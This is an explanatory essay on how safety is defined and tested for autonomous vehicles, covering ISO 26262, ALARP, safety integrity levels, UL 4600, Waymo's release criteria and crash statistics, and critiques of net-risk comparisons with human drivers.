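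A more practical weakness is that the total risk can go unchecked. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, car makers tend to analyse each hazard on its own and call the vehicle safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk, and ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require them to work out the total. Suppose the taxi has 200 separate hazards, each of which injures someone once in 10 million hours. In a fleet of a thousand taxis, each driving ten hours a day, any one hazard would injure someone about once every 1,000 days, which may well look reasonable, but all 200 together would injure someone about every five days.

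Regulators have supplied part of the definition. Nolte and colleagues find that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which cover automated driving, both use "absence of unreasonable risk" consistently and take human driving as the baseline for what is acceptable. This gives developers a benchmark, although neither regulation is clear about which types of harm count. Much of the difficulty then lies in making the comparison with human drivers.

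### As low as reasonably practicable

British law on industrial risk instead requires companies to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats this as equivalent to reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, restates the test as two questions for the operator: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it?

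HSE does attach numbers to this. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, the boundaries are yearly chances of death for one person:

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, or stop |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the limits | Between the limits | Show that any further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth |
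| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Keep to good practice |

HSE also regards the risk of a large accident as intolerable if the chance of a single event killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. It expects companies to follow good practice whatever the estimated risk.

In the middle region, the company compares the cost of a safety measure with the monetary value of its benefit. The withdrawn guidance puts the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentions a suggestion that costs might have to be ten times the benefit to count as grossly disproportionate. Suppose better night cameras for the whole fleet cost £4 million and would prevent one death over their lifetime. The cost is then about 2.4 times the benefit. The company would probably have to buy the cameras if the risk were close to the unacceptable region, but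 could probably decline if it were close to the broadly acceptable region. HSE acknowledges that it is unclear how the multiple should rise in between.

ALARP is clearer than ISO 26262 about who judges whether a risk is acceptable. The operator makes the argument, a team of inspectors decides whether to accept it, and a court can settle any disagreement. But a claim of ALARP doesn't specify a level of risk. Two taxi companies could both truthfully claim it even if one injures three times as many people because precautions cost more or achieve less in its city. *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (61508 Association, 2009) points out that what is reasonably practicable can change as safety techniques and technology advance, so a writer who claims ALARP should also date the claim.

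Applying HSE's figures directly to the taxi would be a mistake. HSE first published its account of tolerable risk in 1988 to inform the public debate about nuclear power, and later extended it to other industries. About 1,600 people a year die on the roads of Great Britain, or roughly 1 in 40,000 of the population. A driverless fleet could therefore quadruple the country's road deaths before the average resident's risk reached the limit of 1 in 10,000. On its web page for *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE describes the document as an account of how it makes its own decisions and says it would not expect the average company to look at it. Companies consult it anyway, and Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that they often misuse the targets they take from it.

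"Reasonably" may look like a loophole, so it is tempting to demand that companies reduce risk "as far as possible". The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act did so. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argue that this wording is unworkable, and they draw on the history of medical devices. When the Commission insisted that the phrase left no room for economic considerations, the bodies that certify devices reported that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants simply told their clients to put the cost calculations in a separate document. That is only anecdotal evidence of how manufacturers behave, but it is easy to believe. A company has to stop somewhere, and a rule that forbids it to mention cost mostly changes what it writes down. (The final Act asks for reduction "as far as technically feasible", which still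 doesn't mention cost.)

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level is a band of failure rates for a safety function, such as a shut-off that stops a battery from charging when it overheats. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the level gives the probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, the level gives the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

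| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the accepted risk. Suppose a battery at the taxi depot overheats once in five years, and the company will tolerate a fire once in 10,000 years. The shut-off may then fail at most once in 2,000 overheatings, a probability of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, so it must meet SIL 3. The company or its regulator must set the tolerable frequency of fires before engineers can use IEC 61508 to work out how reliable the shut-off has to be.

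Now suppose the company moves the same equipment to a hotter city, where a battery overheats every year. The shut-off is as reliable as before and keeps its SIL 3 certificate, but the expected rate of fires at the depot is one in 2,000 years, five times what the company was willing to tolerate. An integrity level describes how far people can rely on one function. The risk at the depot also depends on how often that function has to act and on all the dangers it was not designed to handle.

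The misreading is worse for a vehicle. An advertisement might call the taxi "SIL 3 certified" because its emergency brake has a certificate. If the brake is specified to respond only to upright figures and the taxi drives over someone lying in the road, the brake has met its specification, so it has not failed in the sense that the bands measure. The level also doesn't cover whether the taxi runs red lights. To interpret an integrity level in a claim about a whole system, a reader needs to know which function it applies to and what that function is supposed to do.

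For a single function, a rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 11,000 years of continuous operation, which is far too long to test a program before release. IEC 61508 therefore also prescribes development methods for each level, and a software certificate is largely evidence that the developers followed them. The claim that the software will then fail as rarely as the band requires is an inference from that evidence, not a direct observation.

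ISO 26262 has its own scale, the automotive safety integrity levels A to D. Engineers assign one to each hazardous event according to how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and whether people could still avert it. The last factor, controllability, usually depends on a driver noticing and braking or steering. Nobody is in the taxi's driving seat, and Favarò and colleagues noted in 2023 that specialists had not yet agreed whether to count the automated vehicle's own ability to recover. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses "integrity" more broadly, for the risk of the whole system measured by rates of injury and death, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether a document concerns a function or a vehicle.

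### A safety case that sets its own threshold

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, avoids some of these problems. It counts injury to animals and damage to property and the environment, as well as injury to people. It addresses the vehicle's overall risk and strongly recommends adding up the separate risks, which would show the combined risk of the 200 hazards in the earlier example.

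Its definition of "safe" creates a new difficulty, because the safety case both sets the threshold for acceptable risk and has to show that the system meets it. A system is safe if its risk, after all protective measures, is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", and "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk that the safety case determines. The purpose of a safety case is to argue that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

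Suppose one company accepts a death every 100 million miles in its safety case, and another accepts one every billion miles. If each proves that it meets its own figure, both vehicles are "safe" in the sense of UL 4600, although the first may kill ten times as many people per mile. Autonomous Vehicle International credits Koopman with originating the standard, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Koopman and Widen, acknowledges that the definitions give latitude to whoever writes the safety case.

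The circularity matters less when a company writes a specific criterion into its case, such as "no more than one death in a billion miles". The claim then has a definite meaning, and evidence can refute it. UL 4600 also requires the argument to be compelling and valid, so a reviewer can object to an unjustified threshold. A sensible reviewer will want to see where the number came from and who outside the company agreed to it, but the definitions set no figure that the company must meet. If the case says only that the remaining risk is "acceptable", without a criterion, readers can learn almost nothing about the risk from the phrase "safe according to UL 4600".

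### "Not dangerous enough to be recalled"

In his slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) criticizes the definition in ISO 26262 more bluntly. He writes that absence of unreasonable risk "means not dangerous enough to be recalled", and that acceptable safety requires more. He asks his audience whether they would want to eat poison, something non-toxic, or something edible. "Non-toxic" only means that something contains no poison, so a wax crayon can be non-toxic without being edible.

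The remark about recalls reflects how US regulation works. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and it usually finds one through a pattern of crashes or other incidents. If "unreasonable" means whatever would lead to a recall, the risk from a new taxi with no record of incidents automatically counts as reasonable, so the definition is useless to a company deciding whether to release the taxi.

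A defender of the term can reply that ISO 26262 doesn't mention recalls here. "Valid societal moral concepts" could require far more than a clean record with NHTSA, and a society that expects a lot from driverless cars may find quite small risks unreasonable. So the slide is a better criticism of how companies may use the definition than of the definition itself. The comparison with food is also a little unfair. Habli, too, treats safety as a negative condition. An edible thing is good for something, but the taxi's usefulness is normally a separate question from its safety.

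However, Koopman's proposed additions are more specific than the slide suggests. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that none was definitively shown to have harmed anyone. A company that looks only for injuries its vehicles cause could easily miss the danger to someone waiting for an ambulance. Koopman also wants a check on whether the technology shifts risk from one group of people to another and whether the vehicle drives negligently. Someone defending the older term could count all of these as unreasonable risks. The disagreement is then about whether engineers who start from that term will think of them. Koopman evidently doubts it, and in his own definitions a system is acceptable only if it meets every limit that stakeholders impose. He still keeps a version of the older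 idea. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, he lists "absence of unreasonable fine-grain risk" among several things that acceptable safety requires.

### The case for the term, and Waymo's use of it

In their 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo defend absence of unreasonable risk as a standard. They argue that no activity is free of risk, so the public has to reach some consensus on what it will accept. They add that US law already requires vehicles on public roads to meet this standard. In a footnote, they define "acceptable" as "not unreasonable". This makes absence of unreasonable risk sufficient by definition, but Koopman disputes that it is enough and wants extra safety. How much safety the standard provides therefore depends largely on how demanding Waymo's criteria are.

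*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls avoiding unreasonable risk a fundamental safety principle, and the 2023 paper makes the absence of unreasonable risk the top-level goal of Waymo's safety case. That paper divides the dangers into those built into the vehicle's architecture, those that come from its driving, and those that come from running a service, such as a stranger getting into the car.

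*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a new version of its driving system. One compares predicted collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with an adjusted figure for human drivers. Another compares how well the system avoids collisions that other road users provoke with the performance of a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. Others cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, and stopping where the car obstructs others. If a risk remains above "very low" after Waymo tries to reduce it, the company tracks it until senior reviewers have dealt with it.

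The best argument for the term is that it can cover more than an average. Favarò and colleagues reject the choice between judging a system by its overall injury rate and judging it by its behaviour in single events. A taxi could have an excellent injury rate and still break the rules of the road by occasionally running red lights. Someone who claimed only that it caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have no reason to mention the red lights.

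Waymo can also attach conditions to the approval, such as limiting a release to certain weather or places, introducing it gradually, or capping the miles that the fleet may drive. A cap limits how many people get hurt if the prediction was wrong, though it doesn't make any single mile safer. A risk that is reasonable for fifty taxis may therefore be unreasonable for five thousand running the same software. A claim that omits the size of the fleet leaves out something that Waymo itself considers.

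The guidelines omit all targets on the ground that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure and then on minimum values. Inside Waymo, the specialists responsible for each method recommend targets, a steering committee reviews them, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. The board doesn't combine the results into one figure, and no single criterion automatically decides the outcome. The people who check the safety case did not develop the methods, but they too are internal. As with UL 4600, the party that wants to call the system safe also chooses the standard. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the guidelines, says that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness, and according to the guidelines, the twelve criteria are not sufficient by themselves. Outsiders can now see what kinds of evidence Waymo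 considers, which is progress, but they still cannot tell how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

In 2026 regulators twice took a less favourable view of Waymo's freeway driving. In June Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because the software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*). The company had paused freeway rides in May and resumed them gradually from late July. On 5 November three of its vehicles entered an active construction closure near Burlingame (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), and six days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't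 Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) describes a second recall that followed 11 entries into closed freeway lanes.

Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Regulators acted anyway, so "not dangerous enough to be recalled" is a stricter standard than Koopman's phrase suggests. But the episode supports him in another way, because it shows that the absence of a recall had never been good evidence that the risk was reasonable. The vehicles were presumably just as likely to drive into a closed lane the day before the June recall as the day after. Waymo's reviewers had also let the cars back onto freeways after the first round of corrections, and the cars kept entering construction zones. The state's decision applied only to freeways. Waymo was still providing more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, where the department did not change its permits.

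## Testing the claim "safer than a human driver"

Because regulators have not put a number on "unreasonable" risk, developers often compare their vehicles with human drivers. Human drivers have a crash record, so "safer than a human driver" looks easier to test than "safe". Engineers call this criterion positive risk balance. A system meets it if it causes less harm overall than the human activity it replaces.

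The criterion goes back to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a group of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives that Germany's transport minister appointed in 2016. Under Rule 2 of its 2017 report, licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, in other words "a positive balance of risks". Under Rule 3, unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep the technology off the road if this balance is fundamentally positive.

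The word "unless" makes the better balance a necessary condition, but the Commission did not think it was sufficient. Rule 2 also puts the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations, and rule 9 prohibits offsetting victims against one another. The Commission thought that software designed to minimise the number of people hurt could be justified if it lowers every road user's risk equally. It compared this with vaccination, where nobody knows beforehand which few people will be harmed. Lower total risk doesn't guarantee that everyone's risk falls equally, which is one reason critics want limits on more than net risk.

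The word "promises" also matters because the Commission wanted someone to judge the balance before licensing a system. But most of the evidence for comparing the system with human drivers becomes available only once it is on the road.

### What the comparison has to specify

The term "a human driver" covers both a retired teacher driving at noon and a drunk nineteen-year-old driving at three in the morning. Anyone testing the claim has to choose which human drivers and roads to use for the comparison, which outcomes to compare, how to count crashes, and how certain the result must be. These choices can change the answer a good deal.

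Crash rates depend heavily on location. Waymo's safety dashboard lists 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human-driven vehicles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the human rate there but would be only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix. Waymo therefore advises against using a national average. It also weights the local human rates by where its cars drive, because denser districts have more crashes.

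The choice of outcome can matter as much. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early paper by Waymo's researchers that found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes, over the same 7.1 million miles.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Driverless fleet records give the second kind of figure, because they include every crash that involves one of the fleet's cars. In this example, comparing it with the first kind would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is. US data for 2022 show 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Reporting thresholds also differ, because Waymo has to report any contact that allegedly causes any damage, while many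 human drivers never call the police about a dented bumper.

Positive risk balance compares a system with the activity it replaces, which for a robotaxi may well be a ride with a sober professional driver. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco as a benchmark. It also found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's, so a claim has to specify the automated system as well as the human drivers.

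### How far a fleet must drive to prove a lower death rate

Deaths are the hardest outcome to test because they are rare. Suppose fatal crashes happen at random at a constant rate of $r$ per mile. The chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. If a fleet has driven $n$ miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on its rate is the value of $r$ for which that chance is only 5%:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

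The taxi company's target of 1.2 million hours came from the same factor of three.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. US road crashes were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

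The benchmark has moved since then. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, released in November 2026, estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of the year. The required distance is then

$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.02 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 294 \text{ million miles.}$$

The latest full-year rate, 1.10 for 2025 according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), avoids seasonal variation and gives a required distance of about 273 million miles. This distance increases as human driving gets safer. In 1994, when the rate was 1.73, about 173 million miles would have been enough.

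The required distance is shortest when the fleet has had no fatal crashes. After one, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and at the 2026 rate the distance rises to 465 million miles. After two, it is about 617 million. Even then, the record shows only that the fleet is no worse than the benchmark.

To show an improvement of a particular size, Kalra and Paddock use

$$n = \lambda_a \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_h - \lambda_a}\right)^2$$

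where $\lambda_h$ is the human death rate and $\lambda_a$ the fleet's true rate. The number 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. For a fleet that is 20% better than people, they get just over 11 billion miles, and the 2026 rate makes it about 12 billion. For one that is 5% better, they get 215 billion, because the difference in the denominator is squared.

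Large improvements take far fewer miles to prove. If a fleet's true fatal crash rate were 80% below the 2026 figure, it would have about an 87% chance of having no more than two fatal crashes in 617 million miles. That result would be enough to show a rate below the human one.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. Fleets are now much larger than the hundred cars they considered. By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and it added about 100 million in the next six months. But these miles were on public roads, mostly in a service that was already carrying passengers, so the people who approved the first rides had to rely on other evidence, much as Kalra and Paddock said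 they would.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

In the largest comparison of its kind, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles and the miles people drove in the same areas, excluding freeways. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for the 32% it assumes are not reported to the police.

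| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from the benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the crash counts can be calculated from these. The intervals here are based on those counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the benchmark.

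The reduction in injury crashes varies by crash type. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and in 7 that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. But they were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the peer-reviewed paper behind the dashboard's methods, covered 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at intersections.

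Other people probably caused many of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them. Waymo still counts these crashes, which is right for a risk balance because it concerns how much harm occurs, regardless of who is to blame.

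Evidence also comes from outside the company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, published in July 2026, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The result for police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

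In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries there, and its figure includes later driving. Streetsblog NYC's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that IIHS's low figure may simply reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. A headline about "crashes" that doesn't specify which kind could use either number.

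### What can be said about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that total is enough for proof only if the record contains no deaths. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists one, in a San Francisco collision in January 2025. An anonymous tracker is a weak source, but it is reason enough not to write "no deaths".

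If there was exactly one fatal crash, the estimated rate is about 0.37 per 100 million miles, well below the national 1.02. But the 95% upper bound is 1.75, so the record doesn't rule out a rate higher than the national one. More fatal crashes would raise the bound.

The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving. It covers motorcycles, heavy trucks, freeways and country roads. It also divides the deaths in a two-car crash by the miles of all vehicles, whereas a count for one fleet includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. A proper test needs a local rate for vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Waymo has published such benchmarks and says it will use them once it has driven enough miles.

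Simulation offers indirect evidence. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This suggests that many deaths are avoidable, but reconstructing crashes that human drivers had cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

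### Disputes over the benchmark

Streetsblog NYC calls the human benchmark "way too low", a reasonable objection because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite alcohol impairment as a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover few of the miles, leaving those crashes out would cut the 2013 death rate from 1.09 to about 0.64 per 100 million miles and raise the required distance from 275 million miles to roughly 470 million. British law sets a higher standard, the "careful and competent" driver.

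Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the status quo, which includes drunk drivers, and that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. This is a fair answer to a question about public health, but it doesn't establish whether a passenger is safer in a Waymo than in a car driven by a careful friend.

To match Waymo's injury record, sober drivers would have to crash at less than a fifth of the average rate. Their rate can't be that low if alcohol plays a part in fewer than half of all crashes and most miles are driven sober. So Waymo very probably does better than sober drivers as a group, though not necessarily better than the most careful ones.

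*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo paper covering 127 million miles, found that human crash rates are highest between midnight and 4 a.m., when they are two to six times the average. Waymo had significantly fewer injury and airbag crashes than human drivers at every time examined, so its advantage does not come only from those hours.

Newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers, although another objection to the comparison is that it sets new cars full of sensors against an ageing human fleet. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of human drivers. Waymo's rate of property damage claims was 88% lower than that of all human drivers, and its rate of bodily injury claims was 92% lower. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against people driving recent models, which often have aids such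 as automatic braking.

The correction for unreported crashes is easier to dispute because it applies a national estimate to particular cities. Kalra and Paddock cited an earlier estimate of 25% for injuries, while Waymo uses 32%. Without the correction, the benchmark would predict about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries don't use the correction.

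Some critics point out that robotaxis often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Waymo concedes that this contributes to the lower injury figures, but notes that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much. Injuries avoided because a car was empty support a claim that robotaxis reduce harm, but not a claim that they drive better than humans.

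Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. This keeps the robotaxi and human figures comparable. But it leaves out a collision between two cars behind a robotaxi that brakes for no reason, and the comparison also misses the delay to a fire engine stuck behind a stalled robotaxi. Anyone claiming that a fleet reduces harm overall would have to count these events too.

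Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US pressure group, objects that Waymo has driven too few miles. According to the group, as reported by The Verge Today, Waymo had covered about 0.004% of the miles Americans drive in a year. The certainty of the result depends on how many crashes Waymo has had, not on how many miles other people have driven. The objection is correct for deaths, but chance is not a plausible explanation for 183 injury crashes against an expected 1,024.

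Pooling all the miles could hide a bad software release, but earlier figures allow a rough check. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reports that Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in 96 million miles through June 2025, where its benchmark predicted 159, a reduction of 79%. Subtracting these figures from the 2026 totals leaves 46 crashes in the following year, where the benchmark predicted 278, a reduction of 83%. If the counting rules stayed the same, the record did not get worse as the fleet grew, although a release used for only a few weeks could still have been much worse than the rest.

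Readers may doubt a company's statistics about itself. Waymo lists the federal report number of each crash so that others can redo the analysis, and it takes its data on serious injuries from police reports. IIHS reached a similar figure for injuries, but that figure also depends on Waymo's mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data, so it can include every company that files reports. This method cannot show who crashes less, because a fleet could have the same mix of crashes as human drivers and crash three times as often.

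### Which sentence the figures support

The figures support the claim that "on surface streets in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were in about 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than Waymo estimates for the average human-driven vehicle there." The wording is clumsy, but someone could refute the claim by finding missing crashes, correcting the benchmark or recalculating with later data.

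Shortening the claim makes it stronger. "Waymo is safer than human drivers" leaves out the cities, which matter because the cars have not driven in appreciable snow and, as analysts told Quartz (2026), keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. It also leaves out the restriction to surface streets, so readers may apply it to the freeways from which California barred the cars in November 2026. "Driverless cars are safer than human drivers" extends the result to companies whose vehicles nobody has tested in this way. The record of deaths is still too short to establish that "Waymo saves lives", though that may well be true.

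Zipper (2026) published *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* in January. The title's claim still holds for deaths, but it has been hard to defend for injury crashes in these cities since IIHS published its results in July. Zipper also argues that there are better ways to make roads safer, and Waymo answers that cities can pursue several at once. That disagreement does not affect the comparison between robotaxis and human drivers.

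None of these sentences means that the cars are safe. Waymo writes that the comparison is not meant to establish a reasonable level of safety, which it leaves to its safety case. Human drivers also have a poor safety record. NHTSA estimates that about 36,600 people died on US roads in 2025. Manufacturers could truthfully advertise cars with a 10% lower death rate as safer than a human driver, but if those cars replaced every vehicle in the country, about 33,000 people would still die each year.

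## Saying what must not happen, to whom and where

A comparison of total crash rates would miss delays to fire engines, and it would not show whether most of a fleet's remaining victims were pedestrians. A safety claim therefore also needs a scope that specifies which outcomes count, whom they may affect, and where the claim holds. The fullest proposal for new wording on these points is *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami.

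### Incidents that the existing definitions handle badly

The proposal starts from mistakes that automated cars have already made on US roads. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make them too, but want a definition of safety that covers these mistakes whoever is driving.

In October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the person and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian underneath. The injury counts as harm under every standard, but its cause is harder to classify. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, meaning failures or departures from the design intent. Pulling over after a crash was presumably what the designers intended, although one could argue that losing track of a person was not. ISO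 21448 covers the case more easily, as a weakness in perception or a gap in the specification. But under that standard developers must find enough such cases before release, and Cruise portrayed this one as an unforeseeable freak event.

The 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported are harder to classify as harm. A robotaxi that doesn't know what to do may stop in its lane to avoid a crash, and then block a fire engine. The delay is not itself an injury, so it isn't harm under the ISO standards, and UL 4600's longer list doesn't include it either. A developer could still treat the delay as a risk, because it raises the chance that someone dies. If one such delay in a hundred led to a death, the 74 incidents would cause 0.74 deaths on average, but there would still be a 48% chance that nobody had died. The absence of a proven death is therefore weak evidence that the delays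 are harmless. In practice, developers who use these standards mostly look for ways the vehicle might crash.

Eleven of the 74 incidents (15%) happened near the Tenderloin, a small district with many disadvantaged residents. The existing definitions of risk don't account for this, because they combine the probability and severity of a harm but don't include who bears it. However, the Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places for emergency calls in the United States, so we can't tell whether 15% is a high share without knowing the district's share of the calls.

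Tesla programmed its driving automation to roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The cars did what their designers intended, so this was not a malfunction under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448 it matters only if it creates an unreasonable risk of injury, and a developer could argue that a slow roll through an empty junction does not. The US regulator treated it as a safety defect anyway, and Tesla recalled 53,822 cars.

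A line of Cruise robotaxis stopped in San Francisco's North Beach when a concert elsewhere in the area overloaded the mobile network. Robotaxis usually stop when something goes wrong, and a stationary car doesn't hit anyone. But an analysis of one vehicle's hazards can easily miss the effect of many vehicles stopping at once for the same reason. If an earthquake cut communications across a city, stopped robotaxis could block the streets just when ambulances need them.

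### What a lower total can hide

Positive risk balance doesn't capture these problems either. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept it as a necessary condition but argue that the public will not find it sufficient. Their best-known kind of example is a fleet that lowers total deaths while killing more people of one sort. In the version in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, total road deaths halve but pedestrian deaths double. With the approximate US figures that Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, uses for a similar example, the result would look like this:

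| Deaths per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7,522 | 15,044 |
| Everyone else | 32,478 | 4,956 |
| Total | 40,000 | 20,000 |

Pedestrians' share of the deaths would rise from 19% to 75%. Most people both walk and ride, so many would be safer overall, but someone who almost always walks would face about twice the risk. Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 report for the European Commission which recommends that no category of road user face more harm, even if the total falls.

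One objection is that a city that rejects this fleet because of the pedestrian deaths is choosing to let many more people die overall. Koopman accepts that meeting the other requirements first may mean saving fewer lives to begin with, and expects the total to improve later. Some people will disagree with that order, especially the families of people who die in cars in the meantime. The example is more persuasive as a reason to break down the figures. A developer that sees the pedestrian deaths separately can consider whether its cars should slow down near people on foot, which it would not have known to do from the total alone. Waymo's record so far shows no such pattern, since its pedestrian injuries are further below the human benchmark than its injuries overall.

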